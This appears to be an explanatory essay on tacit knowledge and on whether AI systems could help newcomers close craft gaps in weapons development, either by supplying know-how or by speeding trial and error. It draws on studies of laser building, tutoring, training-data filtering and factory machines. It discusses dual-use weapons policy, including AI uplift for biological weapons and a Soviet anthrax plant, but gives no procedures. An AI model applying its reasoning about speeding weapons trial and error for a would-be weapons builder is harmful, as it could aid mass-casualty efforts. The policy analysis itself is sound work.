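# AI as a source of know-how and as an aid to trial and error in closing craft gaps in weapons work

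## Tacit knowledge and the two roles an AI might play

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, numbers or drawings. For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. Explicit knowledge has been recorded in a form such as a recipe, a circuit diagram or an equation. Anyone can copy it, send it to a stranger or use it after the person who recorded it has died.

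The distinction matters to weapons policy because building a complex weapon takes both explicit and tacit knowledge. Much of the explicit knowledge behind nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but people who have the documents may still be unable to do the work. The craft gap is the difference between what a learner can do from documents alone and what the work requires. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text, which raises the question of whether one could help a newcomer close that gap. It might tell the learner what skilled people know, or the learner might still have to find things out by trying, with the AI helping them understand each failure more quickly.

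### Knowing and telling

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how they do it.

The standard definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge in weapons work come from MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Carrigan 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*), so impersonal means do not convey it well.

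The bracket in that definition covers both knowledge that a person could write down but never has and knowledge that nobody knows how to write down. The difference matters a lot for a system that learns from text, because if somebody could write something down, it may well already exist in a manual or a forum post.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, worked on tacit knowledge for nearly forty years before he separated these situations to his own satisfaction. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he sets out three kinds.

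Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Either somebody is keeping a secret, or the person who knows has not realised that the learner needs telling, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Suppose a friend's cake recipe works only in her kitchen. Her oven runs hot, so she has set the dial low for years and no longer notices doing it, though she would say so at once if anyone asked.

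Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle spell out this knowledge. The explanation would not necessarily help a learner, since a child who memorised the mechanics of balance would still fall off.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a short notice of Collins's book, continues the bicycle example: riding in traffic requires understanding unspoken conventions that differ from one city to the next. Collins's own example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still pass as good bread depends on what a community of bakers and eaters will accept. He holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he leaves open that a future science of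 social life might.

The three usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner because the obvious remedy for each is to spend time with someone who knows. A learner who fails therefore cannot easily tell whether they lack information that nobody happened to mention or a skill that words cannot convey. Much of the disagreement about AI and craft skill is about how much of what learners lack is of each kind.

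### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the study that made tacit knowledge a subject for fieldwork, followed what happened when laboratories tried to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" or TEA laser early in 1970, having kept it secret for two years after first operating it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and a person who had already built the simpler version could put together another in a few days.

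In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had a TEA laser or were working on one, by asking people at each laboratory to name others. He then checked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and the literature, but found no others. He interviewed the members of each laboratory in depth and toured their apparatus, and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

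None of the people Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. By then, about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing each quarter. Part of the trouble was that some early articles were meant to claim priority and did little else. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that learned from others did so through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period, such as on a fellowship or a student placement.

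Visits did not guarantee success either. Teams saw a working laser, built their own, failed to make it work, and went back for more information. Sometimes the hosts were rivals who answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, so they appeared open while the visitor missed whatever he did not know to ask about. Often, though, the hosts did not know what made their own laser work. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it operated.

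The most costly case Collins reports concerned a single machined part. The source laboratory supplied equations for the part's shape, which gave the impression that it had to be made very precisely. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British group had filed the part roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. The first laboratory needed only to be told that a rough shape would do, and it could have learned this a few hours away by train.

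Collins also found that a go-between could not pass the craft on. Every laboratory that acted as a source had built a working laser itself, and two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one failed. This bears directly on an AI, which has read many particulars but has never built anything, though two failures are weak evidence for a general rule.

Success was easy to recognise in this study, which is rare in research on learning. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. But the study covered only seven laboratories, and Collins himself said the case suited his argument unusually well, because the field was too new for anyone to have absorbed its craft as an apprentice. The study also does not show that a laboratory with no contacts would never have succeeded. A British and a French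 laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the device, and Collins accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without even consulting the literature.

Collins's own reading of the result has also shifted. In 1974 he stressed that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. In the later *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says that a lot of what the laser builders were missing was relational, meaning that somebody could have told them. The *Q&A* gives a starker account, in which nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory that had a working laser, but the original paper lists telephone calls among the channels that helped. The difference matters for AI because a telephone call carries only words. The failure of the journal articles in the 1974 study shows that they left things out,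 but it is much weaker evidence that language could not have conveyed those things.

A footnote in the original paper supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. A later article gave unusually full instructions, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and one American laboratory set out to follow them. Collins reports that the laboratory first telephoned the authors to check that the stated tolerances were right, and changed its plans because of the call.

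### Contact and reinvention

Without AI, people have closed craft gaps in two ways. According to Carrigan, a person gains tacit knowledge through their own experience and practice, or learns it from someone who already has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi make the same distinction in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, writing that even an experienced laboratory scientist sometimes needs "either face-to-face instruction or protracted trial and error". The main claim of their academic paper rests on learning from others. They argue that if a generation of weapons designers died without successors, anyone who later took up the work would be partly reinventing it, not simply copying it, and they interpret the history of several nuclear programmes in the same way.

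In practice people combine the two. The laser builders made visits and phone calls alongside their own failed attempts. But each route has drawbacks. Contact requires a skilled person who can be reached and is willing to help, and the laboratories Collins studied mostly preferred to share with people they already knew or who had something to offer in return. Reinvention doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, but it uses up time and materials and may not succeed. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run or find out why, and gave up.

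An AI system could replace part of either route. In the source role, the AI supplies know-how that the learner lacks before an attempt, as a skilled person does in the route through contact. An attempt is one full pass through a task, from preparation to a result that someone can judge. In the accelerator role, the learner is still reinventing the craft, but the AI helps to diagnose failures, choose the next variation and interpret results. Diagnosis here means finding which of several possible causes produced a failure.

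In the source role, the model must already have the know-how, which mostly means that someone once wrote it down, or wrote enough around it for the model to piece it together. Relational knowledge looks like the most promising case. For example, some cook has probably complained in print about an oven that runs hot. In the accelerator role, the AI can help even when nobody has written the answer down, because part of the answer comes from the learner's own work at the kiln or workbench. This requires the learner to make attempts and to be able to observe and report what happened. Neither role gives anyone skill directly. For somatic knowledge, an adviser can at most say what to practise and help the learner judge the result.

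### A potter's questions

Pottery glazing is a harmless example of the difference. A glaze is a thin coat of powdered minerals, applied in water, that melts in the kiln and cools into glass. Recipe books are easy to find, but beginners who follow them still get glazes that crawl, blister and pit.

A beginner who has never fired her small electric kiln asks an AI what experienced potters do that recipe books tend to leave out. A good answer might tell her that the temperature inside a kiln is often uneven from shelf to shelf, that glaze settles in the bucket and needs stirring between pots, and that she should fire small test tiles before risking a favourite bowl. The AI is in the source role here because its answer does not depend on anything that has happened in her kiln, and any other beginner could use it as it stands. The answer's value depends on whether it is true and whether it covers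 things she would not have thought to ask about.

Three firings later, her bowls come out covered in pinholes. She describes the clay, how thickly she dipped the pots, how fast the kiln heated and where each bowl stood, and asks what went wrong. Gas may have escaped from the clay late in the firing, the glaze may have been too thick, or the kiln may have cooled before the glaze had time to smooth over. A useful adviser would use her details to identify which causes are unlikely and suggest an easy way to test the rest, such as putting a row of tiles with thin, medium and thick coats on the same shelf in the next firing. If all three are equally pitted, thickness is probably not the main cause. In this accelerator role, the adviser helps her choose and interpret the test, but most of the new information comes from the tiles.

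The second conversation contains much of the first, though. An adviser that didn't know clay can give off gas would not have listed it as a possible cause. The general advice about uneven kilns, in turn, becomes usable only after she has fired a few tiles and found where her own kiln runs cool. She may also ask in a single message why the last batch failed and how potters normally apply that glaze. It therefore makes more sense to classify each piece of help separately than to classify whole conversations, which would be misleading. The test is whether she could have used the help before her first attempt or whether it depended on what came out of the kiln.

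Some cases are still hard to assign to one role. If the laboratory that could not machine its laser part had asked an adviser whether the part really had to be so precise, the adviser might have drawn on knowledge of what other groups had done, or suggested trying a rough version. Either reply would have saved the laboratory the same six months. But the adviser could have known what other groups had done only if someone had recorded the banister rail example, whereas trying a rough version required no record, just a spare week and some metal to file.

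If AI helps weapons work mostly through the source role, its usefulness depends heavily on what skilled people have written down and what a model has absorbed of it. If it helps mostly through the accelerator role, a model with no special knowledge of the craft could still shorten the work, provided that the learner can tolerate failed attempts and can see how each one failed. Which role closes more of the craft gap, and under what conditions?

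## How much unwritten skill a text-trained model can supply

A common argument against AI as a source of craft skill is that language models learn from text and nobody ever wrote the skill down, so the models cannot contain it. A December 2024 policy primer, *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, similarly judged that generative AI models were "not yet capable of transferring the tacit knowledge needed for weapons development", though it added that this could change.

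The argument holds only if the skill is missing from the written record, a model can state only what some writer has already stated, and the learner still needs the skill in the form the expert had. The last condition fails once someone has built the skill into a machine. All three conditions hold for only some skills.

How much a text-trained model can supply depends largely on why the knowledge is missing from the learner's documents. Someone may have written it down elsewhere, or may be keeping it secret. It may be unwritten but visible in records of what experts did, or it may be a physical skill or a team's shared practice that no record captures.

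### Written down, but scattered

A tip that the standard documents leave out may be in a thesis appendix, an equipment manual or a reply on a hobbyists' forum. No learner could read all of that material, but a model's training data includes a good deal of it. A learner who doesn't know which tip she lacks can ask the model what beginners usually get wrong, which avoids part of the problem that Collins called mismatched saliences.

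OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test that gives some evidence that models know things the standard documents omit. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote unpublished multiple-choice questions on biological threats, choosing answers that a person could normally get only by tracking down a paper's authors, knowing people in the field or having tried the work. Every model in the comparison beat 63 per cent, the score at the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Either some of the answers were in print, or the models worked them out from related text. The scores probably overstate how well the models would teach, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than volunteering it to a beginner who hasn't asked.

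Scattered pieces of advice also contradict each other. If the TEA laser developer with four contradictory theories had published them all, a model could have repeated them fluently but would have had no way to identify the right one.

### Rules that no expert stated

Skilled people often leave a record of what they did even when they cannot explain why. For example, chess players' games are recorded in notation, and online tutors' replies are saved in chat logs. If a model can read enough of these records and put the pattern into words, it can supply a rule that no expert ever wrote down.

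*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths tutoring. The study started from an existing collection of 700 exchanges between tutors and first- to fifth-grade pupils. Each ended with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and expert teachers had later written the reply they would have given instead. The team that built the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say, and condensed the answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The experiment used these steps to represent what experts can say about their own skill.

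Cho and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the thinking process of expert maths teachers under three conditions. In the first, the model saw no exchanges and had to rely on its training. In the second, it read 320 exchanges with both the novice and expert replies. In the third, it read the same exchanges but had to answer in three steps, to match the format of the experts' own scheme.

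The researchers recruited five groups of 100 people online, none with experience of tutoring maths, and dropped those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. One group received no guidance, one received the experts' stated steps, and the other three each received a different version of the model's guidance. Everyone saw three example conversations with expert replies and then responded to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same mistake, so a smaller gap means the novices came closer to the experts.

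| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Gap to the experts (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Model's guidance, from training alone | 85 | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| Model's guidance, from exchanges, in three steps | 94 | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Experts' own stated steps | 87 | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| Model's guidance, from exchanges, in any form | 91 | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

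Novices did best with guidance that the model drew from the exchanges and wrote without a prescribed format. Their gap was 0.52 points smaller than that of novices given the experts' own steps, and 0.93 points smaller than that of novices given no guidance. Both differences were statistically significant. The gap was slightly negative, but the interval is too wide to show that these novices equalled the experts.

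The group whose guidance came only from the AI's training is the closest match to the potter's first conversation, in which the AI also relied on its training. The experiment detected no difference in performance between these novices and those who had the experts' steps.

The advantage of the best guidance was mostly in tone. Its instructions to tutors were to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. About 60 per cent of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try", against about 40 per cent in the group whose guidance came from training alone. Compared with the experts' steps, the best guidance cut the gap in caring by 0.82 points, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The experts' scheme included encouragement as one option in a long list. An experienced tutor could surely have said "praise the attempt first"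 if anyone had asked what beginners forget, so this looks more like something the experts never thought to stress than a skill they couldn't put into words.

Some of this skill was already in print. In a companion study, where GPT-4o wrote the replies, the researchers replaced the guidance drawn from the exchanges with general teaching tips that two American colleges had published. The tips scored about as well overall. The guidance scored clearly higher only on usefulness, by 0.40 points over one set of tips and 0.60 over the other.

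The companion study also showed that the method needs enough exchanges to learn from and a capable enough model. With only one to three exchanges, the quality of the model's guidance was unstable, and the resulting replies scored near or below the experts' own. With more exchanges, the scores rose above the experts' and then levelled off. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, gave broadly similar results. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, replies based on the guidance it drew from the exchanges scored below those based on the experts' steps.

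GPT-4o did the scoring, so the results deserve some caution. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of replies, and their overall ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a rank correlation of 0.71), though agreement was weaker on usefulness (0.54) than on caring (0.79). No pupils took part, so nobody knows whether the better-scoring replies would have taught anyone more maths. Cho and colleagues also did not follow the novices over time.

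The result is still a counterexample to the claim that a model can only repeat what somebody has written, but it is much less clear how far it extends to other crafts. A tutor working by text acts on the pupil only through words, so the log captures nearly all of her performance. A potter's firing notes record temperatures and results but not how hard her thumbs press the clay. The tutoring data also contained hundreds of examples, each pairing a novice's reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake, and few crafts keep records like that.

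*Notes2Skills* (2026), a paper on turning laboratory notebooks into instructions for AI agents, acknowledges a similar limit. A notebook can show how a scientist qualified a measurement or marked part of it as unreliable, but the paper does not claim to recover "expertise that the scientist never recorded".

### Secrets and missing text

A government that classifies a finding will usually also classify the logbooks and test reports from which someone might have inferred it, so a method like the one in the tutoring experiment has no data to use. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that the official American account of the wartime atomic bomb project, published in 1945, said little about the plutonium bomb. According to Dennis, only 50 Americans had a fully trained weapons designer's judgement, even at the height of the Cold War. Because so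 few people had this judgement and they wrote mostly for each other, a public model has very little to learn it from.

On a well-kept secret, a model can offer what officials have released, what has leaked and what outsiders have guessed, and it may be unable to tell these apart. It might also reinvent something from published science, but somebody would still have to find out whether the answer was right.

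*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) supports this account of where a model's knowledge comes from. The researchers filtered text about hazardous topics in biology out of the training data, then trained several models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models lacked that knowledge but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They could still use such information when someone supplied it.

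AI's value as a source of know-how therefore seems to depend on whether its training data includes particular documents. These models were trained on plenty of other text, including science, and did not reconstruct the missing knowledge from it. But they were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and a larger model might infer more from the remaining text. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which specialists treat as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge but which is quite different from craft skill.

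The models could use information they were given, and a learner who reports the results of her own attempts also gives the AI information that was never in its training data. Filtering therefore probably weakens an AI more as a source than as an accelerator. It would still weaken the accelerator role somewhat, because diagnosis, as with the potter's pinholes, also draws on knowledge of the craft.

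### Bodies and teams

The "never written down" argument is strongest for skills of the hand and eye. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, compares laboratory biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A baker can read in a recipe that she should fold the mixture gently, but she learns how gently by getting it wrong a few times. She can use a model to find out what to practise, what a good result looks like, and which video to watch. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, participants with and without AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

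People disagree about how much of this skill the work requires. A reader who says they have worked with DNA commented under Olvera's essay that it exaggerates slightly, and that basic coordination and first-year university chemistry would cover most of what it describes. One comment is weak evidence, but Olvera relies largely on interviews and examples, so neither offers a measurement of the skill required.

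Olvera also mentions AI systems that watch a person's hands on video and give feedback while the person works. Such a system would not be limited to text, but its role would be that of an accelerator, because it would be correcting the person's attempts.

Knowledge that belongs to a team is even harder to put in a document. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* the communal knowledge that a group of scientists and technicians builds up together and that no single member fully possesses. It tends to disappear when the group breaks up. Interviewing every member separately would not necessarily recover it, and neither would training a model on everything each of them had written. Such a model could advise a new team on how to share what its members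 learn, but the team would still have to build up that knowledge itself.

### Skill that moves into equipment

Even when a skill cannot be put into words, later learners may not need it. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a technique for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later standardised the technique and built it into a machine, so a laboratory can now buy the machine and train its staff to use it without anyone having studied with the inventor. Similarly, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in the 1930s often had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley, but some modern accelerators are commercial products.

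Skills that were once unwritten can also be published later. Collins published the story of the banister rail in 1974, so a newcomer no longer has to hear it from someone who has built a laser. Any claim that a skill is unwritten should therefore include a date.

None of these changes required AI, which complicates any estimate of what AI adds. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. An analyst who compared a novice using AI today with a novice from the 1980s would credit AI with forty years of work by instrument makers and textbook writers.

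However, some skills are codified more than others. PCR became a product because a great many laboratories wanted it. Skills that weapons work shares with civilian industry can attract similar demand, but skills specific to weapons have very few customers, and governments restrict the trade in much of the equipment. The unwritten share of the work has therefore probably shrunk most in the parts that are not specific to weapons. Automated laboratories may reduce that share further. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. She adds that experts must still recalibrate today's automated facilities for each new kind of work.

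### The dispute over biology

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the sharpest challenge to the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. In a June 2025 preprint, they wrote more bluntly that assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge.

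Part of their case is about how to define tacit knowledge. A University of Virginia blog post, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), explains that they mean project-relevant knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone expresses it. They then break the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could put guidance on each into words.

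The rest of the paper's evidence comes from cases. It describes a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who made explosives in 2011 using what he found online. It also reports dialogues with three models from 2024 and rates their guidance on a demanding virology task as accurate.

Harvard's Belfer Center says that language models and open-source biological tools can help users substitute for "previously tacit knowledge." *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) infers from novices' results on computer-only tasks that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that general-purpose AI can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

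Breaking the barrier into parts is useful because anyone who invokes tacit knowledge must then say which skill they mean and why words would not convey it. But a model that can give helpful advice on every part of a task may still not supply all the skill the task requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who does not name Brent and McKelvey, objects to this reasoning. She argues that analysts have defined tacit knowledge narrowly, as tips that people could put into words, and have left out the personal and communal kinds.

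Her practical objections are that a novice cannot tell whether an AI's guidance is correct, and that even correct instructions need adapting to the place where someone uses them. The first objection will weaken if models become more reliable, since being unable to check guidance matters little when it is nearly always right. Better models do not remove the second, because a model cannot learn by reading what is different about a particular building, its equipment and its staff.

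The dialogues that Brent and McKelvey report are evidence about the quality of the guidance, but they provide little evidence about what a novice could do with it. The Norwegian case also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the man had to choose between alternatives as he went and repeatedly deal with problems he had not expected. He seems to have acquired the missing skill through practice, which suggests that a determined person may not need a teacher, but not that instructions were enough. By contrast, Olvera cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and trained specialists but harmed no one in its attempted anthrax attack. These two cases don't show how often such efforts succeed.

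Dennis takes a position between the two camps. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a nuclear programme, but will probably make it fail more often in the early stages, cost more and take longer.

A Soviet case that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes suggests how much work can remain even with an excellent source of know-how. A Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon sent extensive written protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it. The designers then came to work alongside them and closed the gaps in their knowledge, but adapting the process to the plant and its surroundings took three more years of experiments.

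## How an adviser shortens trial and error, step by step

The three years of experiments at Stepnogorsk were trial and error, in which people try something, see how it fails, work out why and try again. An AI in the accelerator role has to save time somewhere in that cycle.

*The Problem-Solving Process*, from a book by Eric von Hippel of MIT's Sloan School of Management, divides trial and error into four phases, which people usually repeat many times: conceiving of a problem and a possible solution, building a prototype, running it, and analysing the result. The analysis involves three different jobs, which are noticing a fault, finding its cause and deciding what to change. Treating these separately gives six steps: plan the attempt, carry it out, observe the result, diagnose the failure, choose a variation, and repeat. An adviser who cannot touch the work, whether a person on the telephone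 or an AI, can help much more with some of these steps than with others.

### Adding up the time

A simple formula gives the total time a learner needs:

T = S + N(r + a)

Here S is the preparation before the first attempt, N is the number of attempts, r is the time it takes to run one, and a is the time it takes to analyse the result and decide what to do next. The source role lowers S because the learner spends less time looking for instructions, and it lowers N because she starts closer to something that works. The accelerator role lowers a because she makes sense of each failure sooner, and it lowers N because she learns more from each failure. Neither role changes r much, because clay takes as long to dry and a kiln as long to cool whoever gives the advice.

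Suppose a potter wants to develop a reliable glaze. She spends 60 days reading, buying materials and learning how her kiln behaves, and then needs 20 firings. Each firing takes 6 days, from mixing the glaze to opening the cooled kiln, and she spends another 4 days studying the result and planning the next one. These numbers are invented.

| What changes | S | N | r | a | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
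| Nothing | 60 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 260 |
| Faster analysis | 60 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 200 |
| Fewer attempts | 60 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 180 |
| Faster analysis and fewer attempts | 60 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 144 |
| Better starting recipe | 10 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 160 |
| Better starting recipe and faster analysis | 10 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 115 |
| Instant analysis | 60 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 180 |

Faster analysis alone saves 60 days and fewer attempts alone save 80, but together they save only 116 because the eight firings she skips no longer need analysing. The better starting recipe, which is help of the source kind, saves more than either change alone but less than the two combined. That ranking depends on her long preparation. If she had originally needed only 10 days of preparation, the recipe would have saved 50 days, less than either accelerator change.

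Even if an adviser analysed every firing instantly, she would still need 180 days, 120 of them for running the kiln. Cutting a day from each analysis saves N days in total, while avoiding one attempt saves r + a days. When attempts are slow to run, needing fewer of them therefore matters more than analysing each one faster. If each firing took 30 days instead of 6, the project would take 740 days, and instant analysis would save only 11 per cent of that.

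The formula assumes that attempts are equal in length and follow one another. A potter can fire a dozen variations at once, which lowers N even without an adviser, and she can do some of her thinking while the kiln cools.

### Planning, and what only use brings out

If an adviser could foresee every fault, the learner would need only one attempt. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examined how realistic that is by studying two new machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed electronic components on the dots. After installation, users ran into 27 faults that were serious enough to repair and were later diagnosed. Of these, 22 surprised both the users and the developers.

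Von Hippel and Tyre knew the cause of each surprise, so they could ask whether the information that would have prevented it existed when the designers were working.

| Where the information was during design | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The designers had it but did not use it | 10 | Components slid sideways off mounds of solder paste. The designers had tested with adhesive tape in place of paste. |
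| The factory had it but the designers did not | 5 | The vision system failed on light yellow boards. The factory had sent only green samples. |
| The machine's users created it later | 5 | Users found that they had to adjust positions constantly, and wanted an easier command for it. |
| Other engineers created it later | 2 | A thinner coating on the boards made the laser measurements unreliable. |

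The information already existed for 15 of the 22 surprises. In the five cases where only the factory had it, people told the researchers they could easily have passed it on if the developers had asked or if they had thought to volunteer it. At the planning stage, an adviser could probably help most with cases like these. An AI trained on a lot of writing about camera systems might well ask whether the boards vary in colour.

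The ten cases where the designers already had the information are less encouraging. A circuit board has a size, a weight, a flexibility, a chemical composition and many other properties, and almost none of them cause trouble. Colour mattered only because the engineers decided to use a camera, and yellow was a problem only with the camera and lighting they chose. Ruling out every fault in advance would mean checking a very large number of combinations, perhaps more than is feasible. An AI can list many possible problems with little effort, but a person still has to check them against the real factory, and most of those checks will find nothing.

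No adviser could have supplied the information behind the remaining seven faults during design, because it did not exist yet.

von Hippel and Tyre call the way use exposes faults "interference finding", and explain it with an old workshop method. To make a metal face flat, an engineer rubs it against an inked steel block that is already flat, and the ink marks the high spots. Running a machine in a factory similarly shows where the two do not fit, including in places where nobody had thought to look. Most of the mismatches that already existed at installation came to light within a month, so the early attempts were unusually informative.

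Von Hippel and Tyre also list ways to reduce surprises. Designers can simulate the factory more completely, search systematically for possible causes of failure, hire people who have seen similar products fail, reuse parts that have already worked in the field, and leave wide safety margins. An AI could help with the systematic search and might partly stand in for an experienced engineer. But von Hippel and Tyre regard learning by doing as the default when the precautions would cost more than the faults.

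The study covers only two machines from one company. It also leaves out faults that nobody had yet diagnosed, and a good adviser may matter most for those.

### Carrying out the attempt and observing the result

An adviser can tell a learner what to do next as she works, answer her questions and catch some mistakes before they ruin the attempt. In *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks*, Kraut, Miller and Siegel found that people repaired a bicycle faster and more accurately with a remote expert's help. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004) describes a later bicycle study in which pairs were substantially faster side by side than over an audio link. Giving the expert a view through a camera on the worker's head did not improve on the audio link. The advisers in these studies were human and the cameras are now decades old, so the results show that talk alone can help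 with physical work, but not how much an AI would help.

Observation is harder to do at a distance. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, re-examined how engineers had traced the causes of the same 27 factory faults. In all but two cases, the engineers had to see something for themselves to understand the problem, and people on both projects kept saying "you just had to be there". The engineers travelled between their laboratory and the factory 61 times, driving two to three hours each time, and in 87 per cent of those visits they went mainly to observe or test things, not to talk with colleagues.

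In one case, users complained that the component placer was gradually drifting out of position. The engineer tried to diagnose the problem by telephone and concluded that they must be programming the machine wrongly, though they assured him that they were following his instructions. The problem remained unsolved until he visited the factory and immediately saw that two screws on the camera head had worked loose. The users could easily have checked the screws if he had asked, but he had no reason to think of them until he saw them.

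An adviser can therefore improve observation mainly by telling the learner where to look. The potter might not think to break a pinholed tile and examine the edge, or to note which shelf it came from, until somebody suggests it. An AI can suggest twenty such checks without tiring or travelling, and a learner today can also send it photographs. A photograph of the camera head might have solved the drifting problem, if somebody had thought to take one. The adviser also depends on descriptions from learners, who leave things out.

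### Diagnosis as narrowing

After a failed attempt, the learner usually knows that something is wrong but not what. Diagnosis means listing the possible causes and ruling them out until one is left.

Suppose a glaze fault has one of 16 equally likely causes. If the potter tests them one at a time, she needs between 1 and 15 tests, because ruling out 15 causes identifies the last. The average for n causes is (n + 1)/2 − 1/n, or about 8.4 tests when n is 16. If each test instead rules out half of the remaining causes, the list shrinks from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so she always needs four tests. When each test takes one of her ten-day firing cycles, that is 40 days instead of about 84 on average.

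Firing the same glaze on a different clay might nearly halve the list of possible causes. She can then concentrate on causes that involve the first clay if the pinholes disappear, or on the glaze and the firing if they stay. An adviser who never goes near the kiln can help her write the list, find a test that divides it well, and interpret the result.

Choosing tests well saves more when the list of possible causes is longer. With 64 causes, checking them one at a time takes about 32.5 tests on average, while halving the list each time takes six. With only four causes, the averages are 2.25 and two, so her choice of tests hardly matters. An adviser who knows the craft well enough to cross off 12 of the 16 causes from her description therefore leaves her with about two tests, whichever method she uses.

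In practice, some causes are much more likely than others, two may act together, and there may be no practical test that splits the list evenly. The true cause may also be missing from the list, as it was when the engineer blamed the programming, and then even perfect halving leads to the wrong answer.

An adviser can help find a fault without knowing its cause. In the most drawn-out case that Tyre and von Hippel describe, readings from a solder inspection machine were drifting along one axis, and the engineer in charge moved her investigation between factory and laboratory seven times. The cause was a worn coupling inside the machine. She already had the know-how to take the machine apart and recognise wear, but no reason to suspect that part. After her first visit to the factory failed to explain the fault, she took her test results to experts at an outside laboratory, who suggested a new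 test routine. She refined it and ran it at the factory without finding the cause, but when she reviewed the new results in her own laboratory, she noticed signs of a worn coupling.

### What wrong advice costs

Suppose each piece of advice is right with probability p, and that the tries are independent, so a failed fix doesn't change the chance that the next one works. Fixing a fault then takes 1/p tries on average. That is 1.25 tries if the advice is right 80 per cent of the time, two if it is right half the time, and four if a quarter of the time.

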